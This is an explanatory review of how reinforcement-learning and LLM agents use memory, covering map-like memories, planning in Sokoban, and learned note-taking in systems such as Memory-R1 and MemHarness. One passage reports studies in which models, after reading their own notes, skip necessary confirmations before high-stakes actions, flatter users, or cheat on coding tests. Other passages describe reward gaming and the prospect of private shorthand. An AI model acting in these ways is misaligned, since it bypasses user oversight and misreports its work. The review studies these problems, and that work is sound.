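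At the start of each round, one Pong policy chose among several loops based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Any of the loops would have won the point. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is an odd or even number.

The first analysis suggested that the Pong policy needed no memory, and the second suggested that it needed no observations. Both can be true because these versions of the games are deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same frames. The current frame therefore shows how far the game has progressed, and a count of the steps is enough to predict the frame. A policy can rely on either the frame or the step count, so neither machine shows which one the original network used.

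Merging can also make observations look more important than they are. One Boxing machine had 1,274 states and no decision points before merging, but 19 states, all of them decision points, afterward. A merged state probably stands for several moments in the game, so the machine must use the screen to tell them apart.

A policy that can ignore the screen is a shortcut if the designers wanted a network that responds to the game. Danesh and colleagues write that one could reasonably expect the networks to make meaningful use of their observations. The shortcut depends on the game never varying. In three control tasks with some randomness, the policies still needed observations. After pruning, policies for balancing a pole still had two decision points. In a simulated moon landing, one policy kept 184 of its 195 decision points and another kept 230 of 249.

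### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point, such as five metres north and two metres west, in 3D models of real houses. The agents had an LSTM and sensed only their own movement. They received a reward for getting closer to the target and for reaching it.

In unfamiliar houses, these agents reached the target in 95.1% of runs. Their efficiency score was 62.9%, where 100% means always taking the shortest path. A simple wall-following rule scored 46%, even with a hint about which way to turn at each wall. Agents without memory almost never reached the target. Wijmans and colleagues also limited how far back the memory could go, and performance improved as they raised the limit, up to about 1,000 steps.

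To find out what the memory contained, researchers let an agent complete a route, then copied its final memory into a second agent at the starting point. The second agent, which had been trained to use such memories, scored 85.0% for efficiency and cut out detours that the first agent had made. It did equally well on the route in reverse. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network, scored 13 points lower. This 13-point difference is a fairer measure of what the memory contributed than the 22-point gap between the first and second agents.

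A separate network could also reconstruct part of the floor plan from the first agent's memory. The overlap with the true plan averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for reconstructions from an untrained agent's memory. The agent's past positions were harder to recover from its memory if they were part of a loop that had led nowhere.

Wijmans and colleagues tested whether maps would emerge, but neither the network nor the reward required one, so the map was unplanned but welcome. There is strong evidence that the memory contains information about the layout of the house and that another agent can learn to use it. The evidence that the first agent navigates by a map is weaker, because a decoder can extract information that the agent never uses.

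The same method did not find convincing maps in agents that could see. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that networks learn to build maps only when the task has no easier solution. Consistent with this, a blind agent they trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest paths. It succeeded in every run in that house and in none elsewhere.

### Using memory to plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The whole board is always visible, so a player doesn't need to remember anything. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) nevertheless trained recurrent networks on the game. The best network had three recurrent layers and ran them three times before every move. It solved more levels when given extra time before its first move, which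 suggested that it was using its memory to work something out.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans in the memory of a network trained to push boxes onto targets. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. A probe could predict whether the agent would later push a box off a given square of the board, and in which direction, from the activity in the part of the memory that corresponds to that square. Changing this activity changed what the agent did. The agent built its plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

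Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the test on harder levels. Their probe for the boxes predicted over 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. When they altered the memory to indicate a different push, the agent made that push in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if the change worked for any of the three other directions. A probe for the agent's own movements also predicted well, but altering what it read changed the agent's behaviour in only 7% of cases. Reading a plan from a network's memory therefore does not show that the network acts on it.

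*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced the plans to specific parts of the network. Several channels in the memory each represent pushes in a particular direction, and the connections between channels extend a plan from square to square. Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to a search. Bush and colleagues think the network evaluates possible routes and improves on bad ones. The 2024 study found no sign that the network compares the values of competing plans, but reported low confidence in that conclusion.

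Guez and colleagues hoped the network would learn to plan, although they did not program it to. At the start of some levels, the agent also learned to walk in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carried a penalty of 0.1. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues concluded that circling usually gave the network more time to plan, because it runs its recurrent layers again with every step.

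Several experiments support this. The agent's plans were worse than usual when it began to circle, and they improved about 60% faster while it circled than at other times. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles. The original agent could not stand still, so the researchers also trained versions that could do so at a lower penalty. These agents replaced much of their circling with waiting, and their circling and waiting together took about as many steps as the original agent's circling.

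A rough calculation shows why this behaviour can increase total reward. Solving a level earns 10, plus 1 for the last box. If a solution takes 30 steps and a failed attempt runs to the limit of 120, solving the level also avoids 9 in penalties, so success is worth about 20 more than failure. Six steps of circling add 0.6 in penalties, so they increase the expected reward if they raise the chance of success by more than about three percentage points. In the experiments, six extra steps of thinking raised the success rate by 4.7%.

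The designers did not plan for the agent to circle, but circling helped it solve the puzzle, as they wanted. This resembles the one-bit strategy in Well World, where the agent benefited from the trace that retrieval left behind rather than the episode it brought back. In Sokoban, the agent benefits from the computation that comes with each step, regardless of where the steps take it.

### Reacting to old, irrelevant observations

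Memory can also influence an agent when it adds no useful information. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) built ten games, each with a fully visible version and one that hides some information. In the fully visible version, the expected reward depends only on the current frame and the agent's future actions, so earlier frames should not affect the agent's estimate of future reward. Wang and colleagues measured how sensitive that estimate was to each earlier frame.

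Wang and colleagues tested seven kinds of memory, including transformers and recurrent networks. In the fully visible games, frames from the first two thirds of a run substantially affected the estimate at the end, even though the networks had a direct connection that bypassed the memory. They call this problem "value smearing".

What the memory stores can affect what the agent does. Adding noise to a single frame or shuffling the first few frames of a run could change the agent's preferred action long afterwards. Each shuffled frame was normal on its own, so the effect of shuffling must have come from the memory.

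Value smearing resembles the Pong policy's dependence on the ball's starting position. It isn't a shortcut, because using the old frames doesn't increase the agent's reward. Training does little to remove a useless dependence while the agent still chooses good actions, but the dependence does harm when something unfamiliar happens.

On average, all seven kinds of memory also lowered the reward in fully visible games, compared with a network without memory. Wang and colleagues suspect that value smearing is partly responsible but have not shown it. They focused on fully visible games because they knew which frames should matter there. In games with hidden information, the agent may need an old frame.

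An observation can also become irrelevant during a task. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* includes Color-Cubes, a task in which the agent has to find a cube of a given colour while other cubes jump to new places. In the hardest version, the agent sees the cubes' new positions after a jump but not their colours, so it has to work out which cube moved and correct its memory. Across the paper's tasks, agents with an LSTM updated their memories more reliably than transformer-based agents, which often failed at anything beyond simple retention. According to the paper, transformers have no explicit way to forget selectively.

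### Memories that nobody trained

All these studies assume that training shapes what a network stores, but that influence may matter less than it seems. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) gave recurrent networks random connections, froze those connections, and trained only the surrounding layers, which process the memory's output and, in games with images, also its input. They tested the GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, and the LRU, which updates its memory by a linear rule.

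In a test of remembering one bit, the frozen GRU was perfect for delays of up to 128 steps, the same as a trained one. The frozen LRU was perfect up to 256 steps, and the trained one up to 512. On three larger sets of tasks, covering puzzles, robot control and games played from images, the frozen networks earned on average 89% to 111% of the reward that trained ones did.

A frozen recurrent layer can't learn to keep the cue and discard the rest. It mixes everything it receives into its state according to a fixed, random rule, and the trained layers learn to pick out the useful information. Most of the selection therefore happens when the network reads its memory, rather than when it stores information. In the puzzle and control tasks, the frozen LRU's average score fell from 0.464 to 0.392 when the researchers also froze the layers that process each recurrent layer's output.

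This seems to conflict with the results from the blind agents, where memories from an untrained LSTM were no more useful than empty ones. The tasks may explain the difference, because preserving a single cue is simpler than combining hundreds of movements and collisions into a map. Wang, He and Jin mention an earlier study in which frozen networks failed at tasks that involved counting, which also requires the agent to add up many observations.

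## Do language models trained to manage their own memory put it to unintended uses?

A language model can keep its memory as written notes that anyone can read, whereas the numbers in a recurrent network's memory are hard to interpret. Researchers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to write, revise, delete and look up such notes. There are few clear cases so far of a trained model using its notes for a new purpose. A better-documented problem is that models follow notes in situations where the notes do not apply.

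A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Notes let it keep information that no longer fits. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes a shift from hand-written memory rules to systems that learn some memory operations, and then to systems that learn all of them. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites MemAgent, which reads a long text in segments and learns what to keep and overwrite after each one.

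### How Memory-R1 learns to take notes

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-R1*, trained two language models to answer questions about long conversations. The Memory Manager maintains the notes, and the Answer Agent reads them. The system works as follows:

1. After each turn of the conversation, a language model extracts the facts worth remembering.
2. The system looks up existing notes on similar subjects.
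3. The Memory Manager adds a note, updates one, deletes one or does nothing. It also writes any new text.
4. When a question arrives, the system fetches 60 notes, 30 for each speaker.
5. The Answer Agent picks out the relevant notes and writes a short answer.

Yan and colleagues trained the Memory Manager while keeping the Answer Agent fixed. They gave the manager notes on earlier turns, and it chose an operation in response to the latest turn. The Answer Agent then answered a question linked to that turn. The reward depended only on whether this answer exactly matched the reference answer, and the training included no labels for the correct operation.

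One of their training methods, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), tries several candidate operations in the same situation and compares their rewards. Each candidate gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the candidate's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Training makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely. If only one of four candidates leads to the right answer, its advantage is about 1.7, and the others get about −0.6. But two candidates that both lead to the right answer get the same advantage, however different their notes are. This allows unintended uses, as equal rewards did in the T-maze.

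After training on only 152 questions, the version built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 45.0 on the test questions for word overlap with the reference answers. Mem0, an untrained system with the same four operations, scored 30.4, and a model trained to imitate GPT-5's choices scored 42.8.

The design also limits unintended uses of the notes. The manager writes them without access to the question, so it cannot simply record the answer. Because the Answer Agent is fixed, it can use only notes it can already interpret, which discourages a private code. Yan and colleagues mention that the two models could adapt to each other if training alternated between them, and that would weaken this safeguard.

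However, the reward does not measure whether the notes are true. In one conversation, Joanna, who is allergic to most reptiles, mentions that she is also allergic to cockroaches. The trained manager updated her note to read "most reptiles, including turtles and cockroaches", which wrongly classes cockroaches as reptiles. Yan and colleagues present this as a success because the untrained manager had deleted three useful notes at the same point. A question about Joanna's allergies would probably still get the right answer. Unlike the false records in bit memory, this error looks like a simple mistake that nothing in the reward encourages.

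A well-supported answer and a lucky one also earn the same reward. In another example, the question was whether John lives near a beach or the mountains. The trained Answer Agent selected two notes that don't mention where he lives, one about his childhood photographs at a beach and one about a family picture there, and correctly answered "beach".

### Rewarding the notes themselves

Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, added rewards for the notes to the reward for correct answers:

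r = r₁ + r₂ + βr₃ + γr₄

The term r₁ measures how well a fixed model answers questions using the notes, and r₂ is the share of memory commands that run without error. r₃ is 1 minus the ratio of the notes' length to the original text's length, so shorter notes score higher. r₄ is the share of memory operations that another language model judges valid.

Without r₄, the average score fell from 0.642 to 0.543, even though the agent still got a reward for correct answers. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to disorganized notes. The agent failed to learn good note-taking, and there is no sign that it had found another use for its notes.

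The reward for brevity had a clearer side effect. When Wang and colleagues raised its weight β from 0.05 to 0.2, the notes for two of the seven datasets shrank from 4,000 and 12,300 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 400. The average score fell to 0.525 because the agent had given up useful information to earn the reward.

At the lower weight, the agent seems to have kept nearly everything. For a set of questions about encyclopedia articles, its notes came to 10,100 tokens, compared with 10,600 in the original text. For two sets of labelled examples, the notes were slightly longer than the originals. These lengths suggest that the agent was not selecting much, though they don't prove that it copied the text.

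The reward helps to explain this. With β at 0.05, cutting the notes from the full length of the text to half adds only 0.025 to the reward, while one more wrong answer in ten subtracts 0.1. Wang and colleagues wanted the agent to save the most important information, but on these tasks it could do well by saving almost everything. It was more selective when its task was to summarize books, reducing 15,400 tokens to 2,200.

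### What MemHarness learned about its own memories

In *MemHarness*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to decide when to consult its memory and whether to accept what it finds. They tested the agent in two simulated settings. In ALFWorld, it does household tasks by text command, such as heating a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. In WebShop, it searches an online shop for a product that meets a list of requirements.

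The agent writes short lessons from its past runs, and the system stores each lesson with a description of the situation it came from. During a later task, the agent can retrieve three lessons with a search query. It should then compare each lesson's original situation to the present one and either adapt the lesson or reject it. If none of them applies, the system tells the agent to rely on its own reasoning.

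A successful run earns a reward of 10. The agent can also earn a bonus of up to 0.1 for following the required format, and a third of that bonus depends on retrieving between one and five times per run. The bonus is tiny, but GRPO can magnify its effect. Wu and colleagues compared eight runs of each task. If all eight succeed and their rewards differ only because one run never retrieves, that run earns just 0.03 less than the others. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives that run the same negative advantage as if it had been the only one to fail.

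Training can therefore teach the agent to retrieve even when the lessons are useless. In ALFWorld, the agent settled on two or three retrievals per run, but this doesn't show that it needed them. *Memex(RL)* (2026) reports a closer match between retrieval and success. In a modified ALFWorld with a small context window, retrievals rose during training from one per run to six or seven, and success rose from about 20% to over 90%. This is not direct evidence that the agent used what it retrieved.

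Better evidence comes from switching off an agent's memory after training. Without its memory, the MemHarness agent still succeeded in 83.0% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 85.2% with memory, so by then it had little need for the lessons themselves. An agent trained without any memory succeeded in 76.4%. Wu and colleagues conclude that practice in adapting lessons improved the agent's reasoning in general.

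(The comparison may not be exact. The paper gives identical scores for the agent without memory in familiar and unfamiliar rooms, in all six types of task, so the 83.0% may come from a different set of tasks than the 85.2%. In unfamiliar rooms, the agent with memory scored 85.9%.)

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the agent uses the recorded situations. In one condition they removed the situations, and in another they replaced each one with the situation from a random memory.

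| Recorded situation | ALFWorld: lessons rejected | ALFWorld: success | WebShop: lessons rejected | WebShop: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.7% | 85.2% | 56.0% | 75.6% |
| Removed | 7.8% | 80.0% | 55.9% | 73.0% |
| Random | 13.3% | 84.3% | 63.3% | 73.6% |

The agent rejected more lessons when the recorded situation was wrong, so the content of the record had some effect. Wu and colleagues take this to confirm that the agent compares past and present situations. But in ALFWorld it still accepted about 87% of lessons paired with a random situation.

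The success rates are harder to explain. If the agent relied on the recorded situation to judge a lesson, a wrong situation should lower success at least as much as a missing one. But in ALFWorld, a missing situation lowered success by 5.2 percentage points and a random one by only 0.9. The published percentages for unfamiliar rooms fit a test of about 140 tasks, where 0.9 points is only one or two tasks.

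One explanation is that a random situation makes the agent reject some good lessons, which does little harm because it barely needs them. The larger drop when the situation was missing may have occurred because the agent had always seen one during training, and leaving that space empty disrupted its output. Consistent with this, the agent did worse with the situation missing than with no memory at all.

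If so, part of the effect comes from having any situation at all, whatever it contains. This would resemble the one-bit strategy in Well World, but only partly, because the random situations did change how many lessons the agent rejected. In WebShop, a random situation lowered success by 2.0 points and a missing one by 2.6, so the correct content may matter more there.

In another test, Wu and colleagues had a language model change one fact in the agent's current situation so that a suitable lesson no longer applied. For example, one lesson advised looking on the countertops if there was no mug in the drawers, and the edit put a mug in a drawer. Across 1,000 such edits in ALFWorld, the agent rejected the lesson in 6.4% of cases, up from 0.6% before the edits. It still passed the lesson on unchanged in 37.3% of cases, down from 46.0%.

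In WebShop, the agent rejected 72.1% of the lessons in this test even before the edits, when the lessons should have been suitable. Yet it kept retrieving lessons, perhaps for the bonus, or perhaps because each retrieval gave it another turn to reason before acting, much as walking in circles gave the Sokoban agent more time to plan. Wu and colleagues did not test either possibility.

### Notes that agents follow too literally or too widely

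Two other studies found agents that followed the content of their notes too readily.

Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, gave web-browsing agents notes with advice that was plausible but wrong for the task. They tested five models on simulated websites, using 77 tasks chosen because memory affected the outcome. With the note in view at every step, the agents followed its first recommendation in 63% to 72% of tasks. When they followed it, they succeeded 17% to 31% of the time, compared with 23% to 49% on the same tasks without the note.

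The loss ranged from 2.1 to 25.5 percentage points and tended to be larger for models that did better without memory. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger agents suffer more damage. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that rarely succeeds without memory can't drop by many percentage points.

They then built 231 new tasks, without selecting them by outcome. Wrong notes lowered success by 9.5 to 26.0 points, correct notes raised it by 25 to 31, and notes about unrelated tasks made almost no difference. The agents could use correct notes but often failed to recognize wrong ones. For one model, a warning to verify the notes before acting reduced the damage from wrong notes by 17.2 points but also reduced the benefit of correct ones by 11.0.

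In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) let agents write their own notes instead of supplying them, as Chen and colleagues had. Each agent first had a harmless session with a simulated user and wrote a note about it. The system then loaded the note into a new session with a task that the note should not have affected. The table shows some of the largest effects, all in Anthropic's Claude models.

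| Harmless first session | Later behaviour | Model | Without memory | With its own notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks the agent to stop confirming minor coding chores | Takes a high-stakes action without a necessary check | Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 66–81% |
| Distressed user asks for kindness | Prefers the weaker of two poems when it is the user's | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| User complains about uncritical feedback | Finds flaws in sound arguments | Opus 4.7 | about 1% | 60% |
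| Agent correctly updates outdated software tests | Cheats on coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions | Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |

The effects varied widely between models. On the same coding tasks, Claude Fable 5 cheated in 18% of cases without memory and 19% with it.

Liang and colleagues distinguish errors in writing a note from errors in reading it. A note is too broad if it extends a behaviour to situations in which the first session does not justify it. For example, a user might say "no need to check with me" during a clean-up, and the note might record this as a general rule against asking for confirmation. An agent can also read a properly limited note too broadly.

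Liang and colleagues isolated reading errors by giving some agents the full transcript of the first session, which cannot be broader than the session. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases. The agents' own notes usually led to more harm. A judge rated 599 of these notes and found 93% of them broader than the user's instruction. But a note's breadth did not consistently predict how much harm followed, so checking the text of notes is not enough.

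A note can also make an agent less likely to correct it. In an example from *Belief Memory* (2026), an agent records that a software service failed and becomes less likely to try the service again, so it may never find out that the service works.

These are all errors in using memory, but none gives memory a new purpose. A note about the user's wishes is meant to guide later actions, and the agent does use it that way, but in the wrong place. In Well World, by contrast, the agent was meant to use the recalled episode to find where it last drank, but used it as a marker instead.

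Neither study trained its agents to use memory. Both used existing models, whose developers may or may not have given them such training, so the results do not show how rewarding memory use affects an agent. The agents in *Memory-R1*, *Mem-α*, *Memex(RL)* and *MemHarness* did learn to use memory by reinforcement learning, and there is some evidence that this training does not remove the problem. When Wu and colleagues gave the MemHarness agent its retrieved lessons without letting it adapt them, its success rate in ALFWorld fell to 79.6%, below the 83.0% it reached with no memory.

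### Guessed answers, plans and private shorthand

A trained agent could also fill its notes with plans, a private code or guesses at the answer where its designers expected facts. There are few published cases from 2025 and 2026. Researchers may be missing others, because their papers mostly report scores and print only a few of the notes.

The closest example is from *MemHarness*. While looking for a pair of shoes in WebShop, the agent retrieved a lesson advising it to check every requirement before clicking on a product. Its instructions were to turn the lesson into short, reusable guidance, but it instead wrote down the code of one pair and added that the shoes seemed to meet the requirements, including memory foam and a rubber sole. The published part of the search results gives only a name and price range for those shoes.

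The agent therefore used the text meant for guidance to store a guess at the answer. Wu and colleagues count this as a success because the agent turned general advice into a specific target. The agent departed from the written instructions, but apparently not from what the designers wanted. Wu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

Some rewards could encourage agents to store guesses in memory. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) describes an agent that earns a reward at each step if its notes contain more of the correct answer's words than before. This part of the reward has no penalty for extra words, so an agent that knows the question could earn it by listing several likely answers. This possibility is inferred from the reward's design, not from the agent's observed behavior.

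Other designs try to make sure the notes support the answer. In *AWM* (2026), an agent answers questions about long documents, and a fixed model then tries to answer from the agent's notes alone. The agent earns a positive reward only if both answers are right. If only its own answer is right, it earns 0. This discourages poor notes, but a note containing a correct guess would earn the reward as easily as one containing evidence.

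*All-in-One Memory* (2026) links each note to passages in the original text and rewards the agent when those passages contain relevant evidence that its notes did not yet cover, so an unsupported guess would not earn the reward. *Critical-State RL* (2026) penalizes a cruder shortcut, in which an agent with a full memory erases everything else to make room for a new fact. The penalty is 1.0, twice the penalty for trying to add the fact without making room.

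Whether a plan in an agent's notes is unintended depends on what the notes are designed to hold. In *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a separate memory agent watches another agent work and decides when to remind it of something. The memory agent has a private field for progress, open issues and risks, which the other agent never sees. A plan would belong in that field, but not in Memory-R1's list of facts about two speakers.

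Private shorthand faces several obstacles. The models start out writing ordinary language, and both *Memory-R1* and *MemHarness* include a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *Mem-α* drops this penalty, but its notes still have to make sense to a reader that training doesn't change. Shorthand is more likely where a single model learns to write and read the notes together. The pressure toward shorthand would be greatest if the notes also had to be short, as in MEM1, which *Fine-Mem* (2026) describes as keeping its whole memory in a single paragraph.

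## Can one tell in advance which memory strategies a task allows?

Researchers usually learn how an agent uses its memory only after they have trained it. In two analyses from 2008, Zilli and Hasselmo tried to find out from the task alone which memories could help. They were thinking of experiments with people and animals, in which subjects may not use the kind of memory the researcher wants to test. Their method needs no training and often takes far less computation than a simulation, but it requires a complete description of the task, including everything the agent can't see.

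### The disambiguation matrix

A disambiguation matrix shows how well a memory would separate the aliased states at a choice point. It has one column for each of these states and one row for each observation the agent could have in memory at that point. Each entry is a probability:

D(r, c) = Pr(agent is in state c | observation r is in memory)

An entry of 0 rules a state out. If every row has a 1 in one column and 0 in the others, the memory always identifies the state, so the agent can learn the right action for each row. If all the entries in a row are equal, that memory is no help.

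To fill in the matrix, Zilli and Hasselmo start with N, a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step when the agent acts at random. Raising N to the power i gives the same probabilities for i steps. For an observation held in gated memory for i steps, they take the rows of N^i for the states the agent could have been in i steps ago and the columns for the states at the choice point. If several of the earlier states look alike, they average their rows.

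### The alternation task by hand

Their main example is a simplified version of a maze task that experimenters often give to rats. The agent sees five colours, and green is the choice point. From there it can go left through yellow and red or right through magenta and blue, and both routes return to green. It earns a reward for choosing the opposite side from last time.

The task has eight hidden states. Red and blue correspond to one state each, and green, yellow and magenta to two each. Only the two green states matter for the choice. These are G1, where the agent has just come from the left and should go right, and G2, where it has just come from the right and should go left.

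| Observation in memory | Steps ago | Probability of G1 | Probability of G2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Yellow | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Magenta | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red or blue | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Red leads only to G1, so an agent that saw red one step ago must be at G1. Yellow leads only to red, so an agent that saw yellow two steps ago must also be at G1. Older observations don't help, because the agent has since passed through green and gone left or right at random. The agent also has to know how old its memory is, because having seen red four steps ago doesn't determine the right choice.

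Episodic memory also works. Zilli and Hasselmo assume a perfect record that the agent searches using its current observation. At green, the search returns the last visit to green. One step forward in the record retrieves yellow or magenta, and two steps retrieve red or blue. If the agent recalls yellow, it must now be at G1.

To calculate this matrix, they treat the green states as places where a random walk stops, and work out which one the walk reaches first from every other state. The standard formula is B = (I − Q)⁻¹R, where Q contains the probabilities of moving between the other states, R contains the probabilities of moving from them into each green state, and I is the identity matrix. The method still works if the route back to a green state varies in length.

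At least four strategies therefore solve the task: holding the last observation, holding the one before it, retrieving the last visit and stepping forward once, and retrieving the last visit and stepping forward twice. An experimenter could not tell from a perfect score which one the subject had used.

Zilli and Hasselmo applied the method to 11 tasks, and some of them do separate the two kinds of memory.

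| Task | Holding one observation | Retrieving the last visit and stepping forward |
|---|---|---|
| Alternation | Settles the choice | Settles the choice |
| Two separate alternations, each with its own cue | Partial help | Settles the choice |
| Choosing the lever not used before | Settles the choice if the agent holds the right observation | Partial help at best |
| 2-back: respond if an item matches the one two steps earlier | Partial help | Partial help |

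In the task with two alternations, an observation held in memory helps only if the previous trial used the same cue, which happens half the time. Searching for the most recent trial with the current cue skips any trials in between. In earlier simulations, agents with only gated memory chose correctly about two-thirds of the time.

Episodic retrieval does badly in the lever task because the agent can wander freely, so its last visit to a lever could have led to many different places, whereas in the mazes the agent has to keep moving forward.

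The result for 2-back depends on which hidden states the analyst tries to distinguish. Zilli and Hasselmo tried to distinguish all nine behind each item. But the agent only has to know whether the current item matches the one from two steps ago, and remembering that earlier item is enough. It still needs room for two items, because it must keep the latest one for the next comparison.

### A ranking of memory systems

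*Analyses of Markov decision process structure regarding the possible strategic use* extends the method to combinations of memory systems and ranks three of them by how much they can reveal about the hidden state.

Static associations come last. These are fixed links from an observation to related knowledge, such as from a country to its capital. They provide no information about the hidden state, because two states that look the same trigger the same associations. Storing an association in gated memory can even lose information. For example, an agent that sees a white oval and stores "egg" may later be unable to tell whether a new shape matches the first.

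Gated memory is an intermediate case. A second gated memory is useful if it stores an observation from another time, but not if it copies the contents of the first.

Episodic memory is the most flexible, because an agent can search it with cues from any of the three systems. In "Where Did I Park?", the agent has to name the lot where it left its car. If it searches with its current observation, it retrieves the last time it faced this question, which was before it parked. A static association can help by supplying a better cue. If the question reminds the agent of its car, it can search for the car, retrieve the latest time it parked, and move one step forward in memory to find the lot.

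The ranking reflects the information available, not how easily an agent can learn to use it. The paper notes that each added memory system slows learning by giving the agent more situations and actions to learn about. More information can also make an agent's estimates worse. Suppose that pulling a lever earns 0.5 in two hidden states, 0 in a third and 2 in a fourth. An agent that doesn't know which state it is in expects the average, 0.75. If its memory rules out one of the 0.5 states, it expects 0.83. Across the three remaining states, the better-informed estimate is off by 0.78 on average, and the uninformed one by 0.75.

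### Signals that depend on the agent's habits

Zilli and Hasselmo describe their results as independent of the agent's policy, although the calculation assumes random actions. They prove that the frequency of each action does not matter, as long as the agent takes each one sometimes. This supports one half of their claim. A strategy that the matrix shows to be sufficient will work for any agent, because an agent can't reach a state by being more selective if no series of actions leads there.

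However, a learned policy can create signals that do not appear in the matrix. Suppose the agent in the alternation task always alternates correctly. If it saw red four steps ago, it then reached G1, moved to the right through magenta and blue, and is now at G2. An observation that was useless under random behaviour now identifies the state with certainty. This signal appears only once the agent alternates reliably, so the agent could not have used it to learn the task.

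The "remember one" strategy, in which an agent stores only one of two cues, depends on a habit in the same way. Every trial includes the corridor, so the matrix would give a stored corridor view equal probabilities for the two cues. The view identifies the cue that was not stored only because the agent has learned to store the view after that cue and not after the other. Using position as memory also depends on a habit.

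The one-bit strategy from Well World falls outside the method for a further reason. *Analyses of Markov decision process structure regarding the possible strategic use* fixes the series of memory actions in advance and lets only the outward moves vary. Whether the agent has retrieved anything then carries no information, but that is exactly what the flag records. In the paper's model, an outward move also clears the retrieved episode, so the flag would disappear before the agent got back to the shelter. (The agent could keep it by copying the episode to gated memory.)

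The method can handle a missing memory when the task itself determines what its absence means. If an agent's record covers only the last n steps and a search for the cue fails, then the cue did not appear in those steps, regardless of the agent's habits.

In Well World, random moves make the memory of an earlier move uninformative, so one could probably infer from the matrix why the intended strategy was hard to learn. But one could not infer from it the alternative strategy that some agents found.

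One could replace the random actions with those of a trained agent and treat the contents of its memory as part of the state. The matrix would then show what each memory means for that agent, but only after training. To find such strategies in advance, one would have to try every possible rule for using the memory. This is practical for a very small maze, but the number of rules doubles with each additional situation in which the agent must either store a new observation or keep the old one.

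### Does memory explain how rats alternate?

A strategy can be sufficient for a task without explaining how a subject learns the task. Kastner, Gillespie and colleagues (2020), in *Memory Alone Does Not Account for the Way Rats Learn*, tested this with ten rats on a task that researchers often treat as a test of memory. The maze had three parallel arms. To get a reward, a rat had to go from an outer arm to the centre, and from the centre to the outer arm it had visited less recently.

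Only the second rule requires memory. A rat without memory could always return to the centre, then pick an outer arm at random, and be rewarded on about 75% of its visits.

Kastner and colleagues compared the rats with a reinforcement-learning agent that always knew its current arm and the previous one. They adapted the agent from the model by Todd, Niv and Cohen, but their version did not have to learn when to store anything. They measured learning speed by fitting an exponential to each learning curve. The time constant was 38.1 trials for the rats and 52.3 for the agent, so the agent took about 1.4 times as long to learn. The agent also made the opposite pattern of errors, because the rats learned to return to the centre much sooner than they learned to alternate, while the agent learned to alternate first.

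The agent's input may explain this pattern. The agent learned separately for each combination of current and previous arm. It should return to the centre in four of these combinations, but has to choose an outer arm in only two.

Kastner and colleagues then gave the agent two preferences that it could adjust as it learned, one for particular arms and one for moving to a neighbouring arm. Its time constant fell to 39.5 trials, close to the rats', and its errors became similar to theirs. With only one preference, it remained slower than the rats. The preference for neighbours probably helps because the centre is an outer arm's only neighbour, so the agent can learn to return there without considering each combination separately.

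This does not prove that the rats had these preferences. Kastner and colleagues say another model based purely on memory might match the rats' behavior, though they think it unlikely. Even so, a rat that is slow to learn this maze may have a normal memory and unusual preferences, so its score alone is weak evidence of a memory problem.

### How designers check that a task needs memory

Designers of memory tests for artificial agents usually ask a simpler question than Zilli and Hasselmo did, which is whether the task needs memory at all. Volovikov, Nurtayev and colleagues (2026), in *MIKASA-Robo-MMM*, define a memory-intensive task as one in which

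J*(history) > J*(reactive),

where J* is the highest success rate that any policy of that type could reach. A reactive policy is a memoryless one, though both types may also know how much time has passed.

This definition handles habits better than the matrix does. The best reactive policy can be one that follows a wall to preserve a cue, so a maze with a wide corridor would not count as needing memory. However, the definition does not identify the memory strategy. The alternation task meets the definition, but at least four uses of memory solve it.

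Another measure, in *RMBench* (2026), is closer to the 2008 analysis. It grades nine robot tasks by how many past observations the robot needs to identify the current state. Five tasks, such as putting a block back where it was, require one past observation, and the other four require two or more.

Nobody can test every possible policy on a complex robot task, so designers compare a few trained agents. Volovikov and colleagues tested five robot controllers with memory and one without on six kitchen tasks. The controller without memory succeeded in 1.8% of trials, and the best one with memory in 10.7%. On three of the tasks, all six controllers failed all 100 of their trials. The claim that those three tasks need memory therefore rests on the tasks' design rather than on these results.

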